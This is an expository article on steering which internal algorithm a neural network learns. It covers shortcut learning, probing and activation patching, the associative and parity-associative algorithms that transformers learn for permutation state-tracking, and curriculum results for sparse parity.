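# Steering which algorithm a neural network learns

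## Why one task can be learned by different algorithms, and what steering the choice means

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers choose an architecture, a set of examples and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the examples. They do not specify the steps by which the network turns an input into an output. Researchers call the steps that the trained network carries out its internal algorithm or mechanism. Several algorithms can often fit the same examples equally well and give different outputs only on kinds of input that the examples left out. Steering a network means changing its training so that it learns a particular one of these algorithms, chosen in advance.

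In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists three abilities that would show this is changing, from easiest to hardest: forecasting a property of a model before its training ends, redirecting a training run that is going wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably produces a property chosen in advance. Steering a network towards a chosen algorithm is a small instance of the third, and is usually done on tasks simple enough for researchers to work out the candidate algorithms on paper.

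### How a transformer computes and learns

Many of the experiments use transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single symbols. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current vectors and adds something to them. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the vectors after layer $\ell$ as

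$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The attention part, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between positions using several attention heads in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights for the other positions and brings in a weighted average of their contents. The other part, $\mathrm{MLP}$ (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. The intermediate vectors $h$ are the network's hidden activations, and after the last layer the network turns them into a probability for each possible output. A step of an algorithm that uses another step's result has to come later in the stack, so the number of layers limits which algorithms a transformer can carry out in a single pass.

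Training works by gradient descent. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the network does on an example $z$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ gives the direction in which changing the weights $\theta$ would raise that loss fastest. The procedure takes a small step the other way, then repeats this with the next example or batch of examples:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \eta_t \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta^t),$$

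where $\eta_t$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Nothing in this rule refers to the internal algorithm. Any weights with a low loss will do, and which ones the process reaches depends on where it started and on the order in which the examples came.

A number called the seed fixes those random choices. Running the same program with a different seed produces a different network, sometimes one that uses a different algorithm. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to track objects through a series of reshufflings, and found two different algorithms among models that differed only in the order of their training data.

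### A task with three solutions

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example in which a network has to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars are also larger. The network could therefore sort every training picture correctly using any of at least three rules: go by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position.

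| Rule | Pictures like those in training | Positions no longer tied to the category | Sizes randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | correct | correct | correct |
| Pixel count | correct | correct | fails |
| Position | correct | fails | correct |

Finding out which of the three rules a network learned requires testing it on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind excluded from training, because all three rules work on new pictures made in the same way as the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues trained a plain three-layer network on the task. It did well on new pictures of the familiar kind but no better than random guessing when position no longer indicated the category, so it had learned the position rule. The loss function did not penalize it for using this rule. The researchers add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture,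 could not have learned this rule from the same training data.

This also happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

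Machine-learning researchers call this situation underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes how to detect it by training several models that differ only in arbitrary choices such as the seed, checking that they score alike on ordinary tests, and then running stress tests on them. Disagreement between the models on the stress tests is a sign of underspecification. If they all got worse by the same amount, the stress test might simply be harder.

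### Heuristics and full algorithms

A heuristic is an easily computed feature or rule that gives part of the answer, or gives the right answer only on some inputs. The position of the star is one example. Geirhos and colleagues discuss another, in which BERT, an early language model, scored above chance on a test of reasoning about arguments by detecting whether the word "not" appeared. A full algorithm computes the answer from what actually determines it, so it works on every input the task allows, at least up to the size the network can handle.

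Many networks combine the two approaches. In the reshuffling experiments, one of the two learned algorithms starts with a heuristic, a quick computation that rules out some of the possible answers. It then finds the right one among the rest by combining neighbouring reshufflings into longer and longer groups from layer to layer. A heuristic can also go undetected on familiar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained networks to classify strings of brackets and found a few that were nearly perfect on familiar strings but followed a much cruder rule on unfamiliar ones. So whether a network "really" learned the task may have no yes-or-no answer. One has to ask which computations it performs and on which inputs each one determines the output.

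Geirhos and colleagues trace a network's tendency to learn heuristics to its architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method. Gradient descent favours simple functions. The usual classification loss does little to make a network learn other features once it has found one simple feature that predicts the label. Large learning rates favour simple patterns shared by many examples, while small ones leave more room for complicated patterns and memorisation. More data of the same kind rarely stops a network from learning a shortcut, because the new examples usually contain it too.

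### The levers

Researchers can also intervene on each of these influences. Steering experiments commonly keep the target task and architecture fixed and use one or more of the following interventions.

- An intermediate task is a task on which the network trains before the target task, so that it starts the target task with computations that favour one algorithm.
- An auxiliary loss is an extra term in the training objective, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, often computed from the hidden layers, with $\lambda$ setting how much it counts.
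- A penalty on internal structure is an added term that grows when a particular pattern, such as a certain kind of attention, appears inside the network.
- Re-weighted data changes how common each kind of example is, for instance by raising the share of pictures in which a star sits in a moon's corner.
- The order of the data can change while the examples stay the same.

A curriculum is a planned order of examples or whole tasks, so an intermediate task followed by the target task is a simple curriculum.

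Re-weighting the star-and-moon data means adding stars in the moons' corners, where the original data have none. Adding a few makes the position rule slightly wrong, and adding many makes it useless, at which point the data no longer leave the choice of rule open. This may be the best approach in practice, but it is weaker evidence about steering than an intervention that changes which rule the network learns while both still fit the target data perfectly.

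### Faster, at all, or by a chosen mechanism

Most research on curricula has had other goals. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) surveys work on systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. Its example of a curriculum is Quick Chess, which teaches children chess through a series of smaller games, beginning with pawns on a five-by-five board. Such a curriculum may help a learner reach a given standard sooner, or learn a task that is too hard to learn from scratch. The measures in the survey fit those goals: the time needed to reach a threshold, final performance, the head start on the target task, and the total reward collected during training.

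None of these measures shows which algorithm the network learned. Suppose the star-and-moon network first trained on naming the corner in which an object appears. It would probably then learn the main task very quickly, because it would already have learned part of the position rule. By the usual measures this curriculum would be a success, but someone who wanted the network to use shape would consider it a failure and might well accept slower training to avoid it.

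Getting a network to learn a task is different from steering which algorithm it learns. If a network solves the task only after training on an intermediate task, the intermediate task clearly helped, but showing which of the possible algorithms the network found takes separate evidence. There is also no solution from unsteered training to compare the network's solution with.

### What a test of steering needs

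Researchers first need a way to tell the algorithms apart. The most direct is to test the network on out-of-distribution inputs for which the candidate algorithms give different answers. But different mechanisms can produce the same answers, and some questions are about an intermediate quantity the network computes. In these cases, researchers look at the hidden activations.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from those activations. The researcher freezes the network, collects its activations on many inputs, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe can recover, say, the position of the star from layer two, then layer two contains that information. However, there is quite strong evidence that a network doesn't always use the information its layers contain.

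Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83% accuracy, compared with 80 to 83% for networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63%, still above chance.

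*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an experiment on a probe for true and false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The experiment split the model's activations into features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing equally many features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

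Activation patching tests for use directly. The researcher runs the network on a "clean" input $x$ and on a "corrupted" input $x'$ that leads to a different output. The network then runs on $x'$ again, but with some of its hidden activations overwritten by those saved from the clean run. If the output moves back towards the clean one, the overwritten activations carried something that the network uses. Li, Guo and Andreas measure the shift with

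$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}(x';\, h \leftarrow h^{\text{clean}}) - \mathrm{LD}(x')}{\mathrm{LD}(x) - \mathrm{LD}(x')},$$

where $\mathrm{LD}$ is the log-probability of the clean output minus that of the corrupted one. A value near 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a value near 1 that it restored the clean output. The choice of inputs does much of the work. With two pictures of the same star in different corners, anything that shifts the output must have carried position. Even so, patching shows that a network's behaviour fits a proposed algorithm, which is less than proving that it runs exactly that algorithm. Li, Guo and Andreas say as much about their own tests, which they treat as necessary conditions and not sufficient ones.

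A steering experiment also needs many seeds and an unsteered baseline. If half of all unsteered networks learn algorithm A, three out of three steered networks will learn it one time in eight even if steering has no effect. Ten out of ten would be convincing, since the chance of that is about one in a thousand. But if the unsteered rate is 90%, ten out of ten happens by luck about a third of the time. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes a related point about medical imaging, where variation between seeds of one model raises the evidence needed to claim that another model is better. Counting the networks that learned each algorithm is usually more informative than averaging their scores. If half score 100% on the out-of-distribution test and half score 0%, the average is 50%, even though no network scored near that.

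Finally, besides teaching its content, an extra stage of training adds update steps, moves the weights away from their random starting values and teaches the network the format of the data. Any of these side effects might change which algorithm the network learns later. To test for them, a control run can use a stage of the same length and format with the relevant content removed. Li, Guo and Andreas, for example, first trained some models to predict random sequences of the same symbols, and this extra stage did not change the proportions that went on to learn each algorithm. For an auxiliary loss, a suitable control would keep the extra term but scramble its targets.

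## Tracking shuffled objects: the two algorithms language models learn

The task Li and colleagues chose for their reshuffling experiments has only a few plausible algorithms. This let them work out in advance what each algorithm would look like inside a network, then train networks to see which description fitted.

### The task and a worked example

The task involves a row of objects and a series of actions, each of which is a permutation, or rearrangement, of the row. The permutation 213, for example, swaps the first two objects and leaves the third in place. The six permutations of three objects make up the group $S_3$, and the 120 permutations of five objects make up $S_5$. Because these sets are groups, doing one permutation after another always has the same effect as some single permutation in the set.

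The network reads actions $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$ and after each one has to output the current state, which is the running product

$$s_t = a_0 a_1 \cdots a_t,$$

with the actions applied from left to right. The state is the single permutation that has the same effect as all the actions so far. Here is an example with three objects and four actions:

| Action | Effect | Row afterwards | Parity of action |
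|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A B C | |
| 213 | swaps places 1 and 2 | B A C | odd |
| 231 | moves everything one place right, last to front | C B A | even |
| 132 | swaps places 2 and 3 | C A B | odd |
| 321 | swaps places 1 and 3 | B A C | odd |

The final row is B A C, so the final state is 213.

A network can also get this answer by combining the actions in pairs. The actions 213 and 231 together have the same effect as 321, and the actions 132 and 321 together have the same effect as 312. Doing 321 and then 312 gives 213 again. Permutations are associative, meaning that $a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$, so the network can compute both products at the same time and then combine them. The product of the second pair, 312, describes what the last two actions do to any row, not a state the row was ever in.

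A cheaper computation gives part of the answer. The parity of a permutation is odd or even according to the number of two-object swaps needed to make it, and parities add up:

$$\epsilon(s_t) = \sum_i \epsilon(a_i) \bmod 2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is 0 for even and 1 for odd. The example has three odd actions, so the final state must be odd. Only three of the six states are odd (A C B, B A C and C B A), so a guess based on parity alone is right one time in three, compared with one in six for a blind guess. In $S_5$, parity leaves 60 of the 120 states. Finding the parity only requires counting odd actions, and their order makes no difference.

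### Why five objects can stand in for other problems

Following a chess game, a computer program or a story also means updating a state event by event. Computer scientists classify many such problems by the depth of the circuit they need. A problem belongs to the class $\mathrm{NC}^1$ if circuits of two-input gates can solve it with a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length, so that doubling the input adds only a fixed number of layers. Examples include evaluating an expression made of "and", "or" and "not", and simulating a machine with a fixed number of states. In 1986 David Barrington proved that every problem in this class can be rewritten as a product of permutations of five objects.

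In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, for example, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) encode each permutation of five objects as a series of chess moves. The moves are all legal if we ignore the rule about draws by repetition. Any system that could track the board through such a game could therefore solve the $S_5$ problem.

The $S_3$ problem is easier and belongs to $\mathrm{TC}^0$, a class whose circuits have a fixed depth but may use gates that count their active inputs. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size cannot solve problems like $S_5$ at every length in one pass, unless $\mathrm{TC}^0$ and $\mathrm{NC}^1$ are the same class, which most theorists doubt. Such a transformer could still solve them up to a limited length.

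Barrington's result is about how hard these problems are, so it doesn't imply that a network would solve chess and $S_5$ with the same internal algorithm. Li and colleagues also leave open whether the mechanisms they found operate when a model reads ordinary text.

### Four candidate algorithms

The **sequential algorithm** applies one action per layer, so the state after action $t$ becomes available at layer $t$. A person working by hand would do the same, but a hundred actions would take about a hundred layers, and Pythia-160M, the model in most of the experiments, has twelve. A layer could in principle handle several consecutive actions, but Liu and colleagues point out that this requires extremely wide layers unless the model uses the structure of the problem.

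The **parallel algorithm** needs a fixed number of layers whatever the length, and a solution of this kind exists for $S_3$. To see how it works, number the places 0, 1 and 2. Every action then moves the object at place $p$ to place $e\,p + c$ (mod 3), where $e$ is $+1$ for even actions and $-1$ for odd ones, and $c$ is a shift. After $t$ actions, an object that started at $p$ is at $E_t\,p + C_t$, where

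$$E_t = e_0 e_1 \cdots e_t, \qquad C_t = E_t \sum_{i \le t} E_i c_i \pmod 3.$$

One round of counting gives all the signs $E_i$, and a second adds up the signed shifts. In the example, the pairs $(e, c)$ are $(-1,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,2)$, so the signs $E_i$ are $-1, -1, 1, -1$. The sum is $-4$, and $C_3 = 4 = 1$ (mod 3). The final state sends $p$ to $-p+1$, which is 213 again. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) describes the same split as two linked machines, a two-state machine for parity and a three-state machine that rotates in a direction set by the parity.

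The **associative algorithm (AA)** extends the trick of working in pairs. Position $t$ starts with its own action, $G_0(t) = a_t$. If $G_l(t)$ is the product it holds after layer $l$, then

$$G_l(t) = G_{l-1}\big(t-2^{l-1}\big)\; G_{l-1}(t).$$

Each layer combines two neighbouring groups of actions, so a position holds the product of the last 2 actions after one layer, the last 4 after two, and the last $2^l$ after $l$ layers. Six layers cover 64 actions and seven cover 128, so sequences of 100 actions need seven layers.

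This construction comes from earlier theory. Liu and colleagues used it to prove that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine for $T$ steps with depth proportional to $\log T$, and Li and colleagues also compare AA to a construction by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives a version that reuses the same layers and works at any length $n$ with $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers. For a hundred actions that is 33 layers, far more than Pythia-160M has, so the formula shows how many layers are enough rather than how many a trained network needs.

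The **parity-associative algorithm (PAA)** computes the answer in two parts at each position. It first computes the parity of the state by counting, which takes a few early layers. It then computes the rest of the answer, which Li and colleagues call the parity complement, by grouping as in AA. They knew of no earlier proposal of this method, and deliberately left the rule for combining two complements vague. The $S_3$ formulas suggest that the rule is awkward, because combining the complements also requires parity. If one group of actions has shift $C$ and the next has sign $e$ and shift $c$, the combined shift is $eC + c$, which depends on the sign.

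### What each algorithm should look like from inside

Li and colleagues trained two linear probes at every layer, one for the state and one for its parity. They also used prefix patching, a form of activation patching. They ran the model on a corrupted sequence that differed from the clean one only in its first action, and restored the clean activations at one layer for every position from the start up to some point. The prefix length needed to recover the clean answer indicates how far information about the first action has moved along the sequence by that layer.

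| Algorithm | Layers for $T$ actions | Prefix needed to restore the answer | State probe | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | about $T$ | one position longer per layer | improves linearly | improves linearly, or stays at chance |
| Parallel | fixed | short up to a fixed layer; no prefix works after it | perfect from a fixed layer | perfect from a fixed layer |
| AA | about $\log_2 T$ | doubles at each layer | improves exponentially | improves exponentially, or stays at chance |
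| PAA | about $\log_2 T$ | depends on parity | improves exponentially | perfect from a fixed early layer |

PAA's prediction is the most distinctive, and it depends on whether the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity. If they do, the parity record needs no correction, and patching should give the doubling pattern of AA. If they don't, patching after the parity layers is too late to correct that record, and the model should give an answer with the wrong parity. Averaging over both kinds of sequence produces a zone in which patching restores the right answer about half the time.

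### What the trained models did

For each group, Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 actions, used 90% for training and kept the rest for analysis. There are $6^{100}$ possible sequences for $S_3$ alone, so memorising the training set would help little on new ones. They took Pythia-160M, which had already been trained on a large collection of ordinary text, and trained it for 20 passes through the permutation data, scoring its predicted state after every action.

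On both $S_3$ and $S_5$, the trained models fell into two clusters, one matching the signatures of AA and the other those of PAA. Probing and patching always gave the same classification for a given model.

The researchers found no sign of the sequential or parallel algorithm. The absence of the sequential algorithm isn't surprising with twelve layers and a hundred actions. The absence of the parallel one on $S_3$ is more interesting, because a short solution exists and training didn't find it. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories of transformer ability with experiments and found the same weakness more generally. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy, which often rest on handcrafted solutions that training may not find.

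Several further results support the claim that PAA models handle parity separately:

- When the clean and corrupted answers differed in parity, patching a PAA model before roughly layers 3 to 5 gave answers with the right parity, and patching later gave answers with the wrong one. AA models showed the doubling pattern in both cases.
- From around the second layer of PAA models trained on $S_3$, probes put a probability of about one third on the correct state, exactly what parity alone allows.
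- PAA models had "parity heads", attention heads that attend mainly to odd actions. The researchers scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it paid significantly more attention to odd actions than to even ones. The top scores on $S_3$ were 90.1% in a PAA model and 3.3% in an AA model. On $S_5$ they were 83.6% and 5.9%.

In the hidden activations near the last layer of the $S_3$ PAA models, the six states formed a triangular prism, with the even states at one end and the odd states at the other, so each long edge joined an even state to an odd one. The pairings varied between models. In one arrangement that Li and colleagues describe, the two states on an edge put the third object in the same place, so parity and the position of that object together determine the state. A three-dimensional view of one $S_5$ PAA model also showed the parities separated, but it showed only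 four clusters for the rest of the answer, far too few to distinguish the 60 states of each parity.

Finding parity in an early layer is better evidence of PAA than finding it only in the final layer. In some AA models a probe could recover parity from the final layer, because the whole state is available there, so recovering parity is not enough to identify PAA.

The two types of model also failed differently on long sequences. Both were nearly perfect up to about the training length and then got much worse. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy first fell below 98%. In AA models, this length was the same for the state and its parity. In PAA models, it was shorter for the state. AA models generally did better on long sequences.

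Liu and colleagues offer a likely reason why parity eventually fails too. A network can find parity by counting the odd actions and learning which totals are even, but a longer sequence may produce totals that never came up in training. In their experiments on parity, accuracy fell on inputs whose counts were rare in the training data.

### How much the signatures establish

The signatures are necessary but not sufficient, so their absence is fairly strong evidence against the sequential and parallel algorithms, but a model that shows them could still be using an algorithm other than AA or PAA.

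Some alternatives to AA would also make a network's probes improve roughly exponentially over a dozen layers. The network could merge three groups at a time, for example, or use overlapping groups. The attention patterns don't rule these out. In AA models, Li and colleagues found a tree in which later layers attended to positions increasingly far apart, as expected under AA. But the tree had redundant and crossing branches, and they suspect it is several trees laid over one another.

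The explanation of PAA is less complete, because it lacks the rule for combining complements. Li and colleagues think the models may combine them in a brittle way, perhaps using heuristics or memorised cases. This would fit with PAA models losing the state before they lose its parity.

I would therefore treat "AA" and "PAA" as names for two families of networks. There is good evidence that PAA networks compute parity early and separately, and that AA networks don't. The evidence about exactly how either family computes the rest is weaker. The coarse distinction may be enough for steering if the two families behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, which the failures on long sequences suggest they do.

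### Learning speed as a test of the algorithm

*Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) suggests defining a network's algorithm by how quickly the network learns other tasks, rather than by the steps found inside it. Suppose a network has learned to turn $x$ into $2x + 2$. It might double the input and then add 2, or add 1 and then double. The two methods agree on every input, so no out-of-distribution test can tell them apart, but they differ in how much has to change when the task does. If the network doubles first, switching to $4x+2$ changes one number and switching to $4x+4$ changes two. If it adds first, $4x+4$ requires changing only one number, because it equals $4(x+1)$, while $4x+2$ requires changing both, because it equals $4(x+\tfrac12)$.

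Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, tried this on 100 small networks that had learned $2x+2$. They trained each network further on six pairs of new functions, such as $4x+2$ and $4x+4$, and attributed an algorithm to it if at least five pairs indicated the same one. They classified 13 networks as doubling first and 54 as adding first, and left 33 unclassified. Probes couldn't distinguish the two algorithms, because they recovered both $2x$ and $x+1$ perfectly from every layer. Comparing the networks' activations and weights didn't reliably separate the groups either.

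If each pair were a coin flip, the chance of reaching a verdict on 67 or more networks would be below $10^{-13}$. But the six pairs are close variants of a single comparison, and a network that learns $4x+4$ faster than $4x+2$ will probably also learn $8x+8$ faster than $8x+2$, whatever the cause. The result shows that networks differ consistently in what they learn quickly, but it is weaker evidence that they differ in their algorithms.

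Morrison and colleagues also built a tiny network by hand whose parts plainly double the input and then add 2. Under ordinary gradient descent, the learning-speed test identified those steps. When they added a term to the learning rule that pulled the weights towards one another, the test gave $2(x+1)$ for the same network, which means adding 1 and then doubling. They present this as a dilemma between rejecting the test and accepting that a network's algorithm depends partly on its learning rule. If an algorithm is the series of steps by which a trained network produces its output, rejecting the test looks better, since a new learning rule doesn't change those steps until training resumes.

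Learning speed could still provide additional evidence about permutations. A PAA model already computes parity in its early layers, so it should be faster than an AA model at learning to output parity alone. If it isn't, that would count against the classification.

### Parity as the part of the answer that ignores order

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, help explain why parity appears in these networks. They trained small transformers from scratch on many groups. After the first few actions, the networks typically identified the correct class of possible states and spread their predictions almost evenly over its members. This class usually captured all that can be worked out about the state from the actions without knowing their order. In $S_3$, $S_4$ and $S_5$ that is parity, but in other groups it is a different property.

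If the class contains $f$ states, a network that knows only the class should be right $1/f$ of the time. This prediction has no adjustable parameter, and it fitted closely:

| Group | What order-free information gives | States left | Predicted accuracy | Measured, when the class was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_3$ | parity | 3 | 33.33% | 33.32–33.39% |
| $A_4$ (even permutations of four objects) | one of three classes | 4 | 25% | 25.00–25.02% |
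| $S_4$ | parity | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% |
| $S_5$ | parity | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |

$A_4$ is the most informative row. All its members are even, so parity is useless, and the networks instead tracked another quantity that doesn't depend on the order of the actions. Rearranging the earlier actions also made little difference to the networks' predictions, as expected if they were ignoring order.

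Zhang and Li proved a limit for any predictor that sees how often each action occurred but not the order. If the actions are random and equally likely, its best possible accuracy after $t$ actions is never below $1/f$, and exceeds it by at most

$$\frac{f-1}{f}\,\sqrt{(t+3)\,2^{-(t+1)}}.$$

For $S_3$ after 20 actions, this allows at most 33.6%, so the networks were doing about as well as they could without using order. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) concludes from the same arithmetic that a shallow circuit can always compute the order-free class and guess within it. A test meant to limit shallow solutions to the accuracy of blind guessing therefore needs a group such as $A_5$, the even permutations of five objects, which has no such class.

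These small transformers resemble PAA models that never completed the second stage. One network trained on $S_4$ for five million updates reliably gave exact answers for only the first nine actions. Beyond 16 actions, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time, but when it did, it got the exact state right only 8.28% of the time. The standard network's four layers probably contributed, since four rounds of doubling cover only 16 actions. Zhang and Li also found that the training signals for telling members of a class apart largely cancelled out when averaged over examples, but their tests didn't establish whether this cancellation stops learning.

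Recurrent networks, which read one action at a time and update a running memory, learned other partial solutions. On $A_5$, all six successfully trained networks went through a stage where they tracked the positions of two of the five objects, which leaves three possible states. Zhang and Li copied the part of the memory that held these positions from one run into another, and the predictions followed the copied positions 90.0 to 99.9% of the time over the next 50 actions.

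The standard transformers in their survey never showed this kind of solution, and the algebra suggests a reason. Someone who knows where two objects are can work out where they will be after each new action. A grouping algorithm also has to summarise later stretches of the sequence before it knows where the two objects will be when those stretches begin, so following two objects isn't enough. Parities can still be grouped, because the parities of two stretches add. Zhang and Li present the contrast only as an observation about the networks they trained, and they found one exception in a transformer with added feedback from earlier positions.

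### Other ways of training, and larger models

The models that Li and colleagues studied received the correct state after every action. Training rarely provides this much supervision, and transformers do worse with less. When Liu and colleagues hid a growing share of the states in $S_5$ training, their transformers could fail to find good solutions, while a recurrent network was unaffected. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned permutation tasks into code snippets that occasionally print the state, and trained models to predict the next token, as language models normally do. Recurrent networks capable of state tracking did well on these tasks, but transformers failed.

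*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts problems into four levels corresponding to kinds of assignment in a program: setting a variable once, overwriting it with a new value, updating it from its own value (as in `x = x + 5`), and swapping two variables. $S_3$ is at the third level and $S_5$ at the fourth. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained directly on these problems, did not fully learn the swapping level even at the lengths used in training. Ordering the training data from easy to hard made little difference. Four recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the first two levels but fell to chance on the other two as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

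Some transformers learn AA or PAA under favourable conditions, but a commercial model may not use either of them every time it follows a changing situation. It can also write out intermediate steps, and because each step gets a fresh pass through the model's layers, this makes the sequential algorithm possible. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to do this on parity by having them write down intermediate states and favour recent tokens. These models stayed accurate on sequences longer than any in training, where the single-pass versions failed. Writing out steps does not always work, though. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on five documents, each with 1,000 room swaps to follow by reasoning alone. Three models solved all five documents, and five solved at most one.

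## Hidden parity: why an earlier stage of training can decide what is learned later

In the permutation task, parity is only one part of the answer. For a simpler problem in which parity is the whole answer, theorists can prove that an earlier stage of training affects what a network learns later, and show why.

The network receives a row of $d$ bits, each either $+1$ or $-1$. Only $k$ of the bits matter, and nobody tells the network which. The label is $+1$ if an even number of the relevant bits are $-1$, and $-1$ otherwise, which is the same as multiplying the relevant bits together. If $S$ is the hidden set of relevant bits,

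$$y = \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

Researchers call this problem sparse parity when $k$ is much smaller than $d$.

Without the earlier stage, a network often learns nothing useful, so these results concern whether it finds a solution at all rather than which of two it learns. They are still relevant to steering because they show how a first stage can leave something in the weights that the network would learn only very slowly from the target data, and that may not show up in its scores on the target task.

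### Why being nearly right earns nothing

Suppose that the label is $x_1x_2x_3$, that every bit is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and that a network has already found $x_1$ and $x_2$. The product $x_1x_2$ agrees with the label whenever $x_3 = +1$, which is half the time, so it predicts the label no better than a coin flip. The same holds for any wrong set of bits $T$. Multiplying the two products cancels the bits they share, and what remains averages to zero:

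$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i \in S} x_i \prod_{j \in T} x_j\Big] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T = S, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A guess with all but one of the right bits therefore scores exactly the same as a guess with none of them. If six of 100 bits are relevant, there are about 1.2 billion possible sets of six.

Each example rules out about half of the remaining sets, so thirty examples would typically leave only a couple of candidates. If the labels contain no errors, ordinary algebra (Gaussian elimination) finds the set quickly from about $d$ examples. The problem is hard for gradient descent because it works with averages over examples, and these averages don't show when a set is partly correct. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that a method that only has access to noisy averages needs on the order of $d^k$ of them.

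Neural networks do learn small cases. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on 10 to 30 bits, of which two to four were relevant. Across a wide range of settings, at least a fifth of the runs succeeded within 100,000 steps at one of the learning rates tried. Accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. Two results suggest that the networks were not searching blindly until they made a lucky guess. A blind search is more likely to end on its first try than on any other single try, but the researchers saw no early successes in a million runs. Runs with the same starting weights and different data also took similar amounts of time.

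The network finds the relevant bits through a faint signal that its own neurons create. For example, a neuron might be active only when at least half of the bits are $+1$. Among the inputs that activate it, the bits are no longer independent, and the average gradient is slightly larger for relevant bits than for irrelevant ones. For this neuron, Barak and colleagues calculate a difference of about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$. Averaging over $N$ examples leaves a random error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so detecting the difference takes roughly $d^{k-1}$ examples. In their experiments, the weights moved steadily away from their starting values throughout the period when accuracy did not improve.

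### Biased bits give partial credit

Now suppose that the bits are still independent but lean towards $+1$, with mean $m$. The label's mean is $m^k$. Multiplying the label by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits, with mean $m^{k-1}$. Multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives a product of $k+1$ bits, with mean $m^{k+1}$. Subtracting the product of the two separate means, $m \cdot m^k$, gives the covariance:

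$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, y) = \begin{cases} m^{k-1} - m^{k+1} & \text{if bit } i \text{ is relevant,} \\ 0 & \text{if it is not.} \end{cases}$$

With three relevant bits and $m = 0.8$, the covariance between the label and a relevant bit is $0.64 - 0.41 = 0.23$. In this example 90% of the bits are $+1$, so for any relevant bit, the other two are usually both $+1$ and the label tends to equal that bit.

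| | Label is $+1$ when the bit is $+1$ | Label is $+1$ when the bit is $-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant bit | 82% | 18% |
| Irrelevant bit | 75.6% | 75.6% |

A network can now discover each relevant bit separately, but it then still has to learn parity on uniform bits, where every value is equally likely.

*A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) tested this two-stage curriculum with 20 relevant bits out of 100. In one version, each bit was $+1$ with probability $39/40$ in the first stage, so its mean was $m = 0.95$. This is almost exactly the mean that maximises the covariance, $m = \sqrt{(k-1)/(k+1)}$, which is about 0.951 for $k = 20$. A network with one layer of 100 hidden units learned the task in 16,000 passes. Without the first stage, it still did no better than chance after 25,000.

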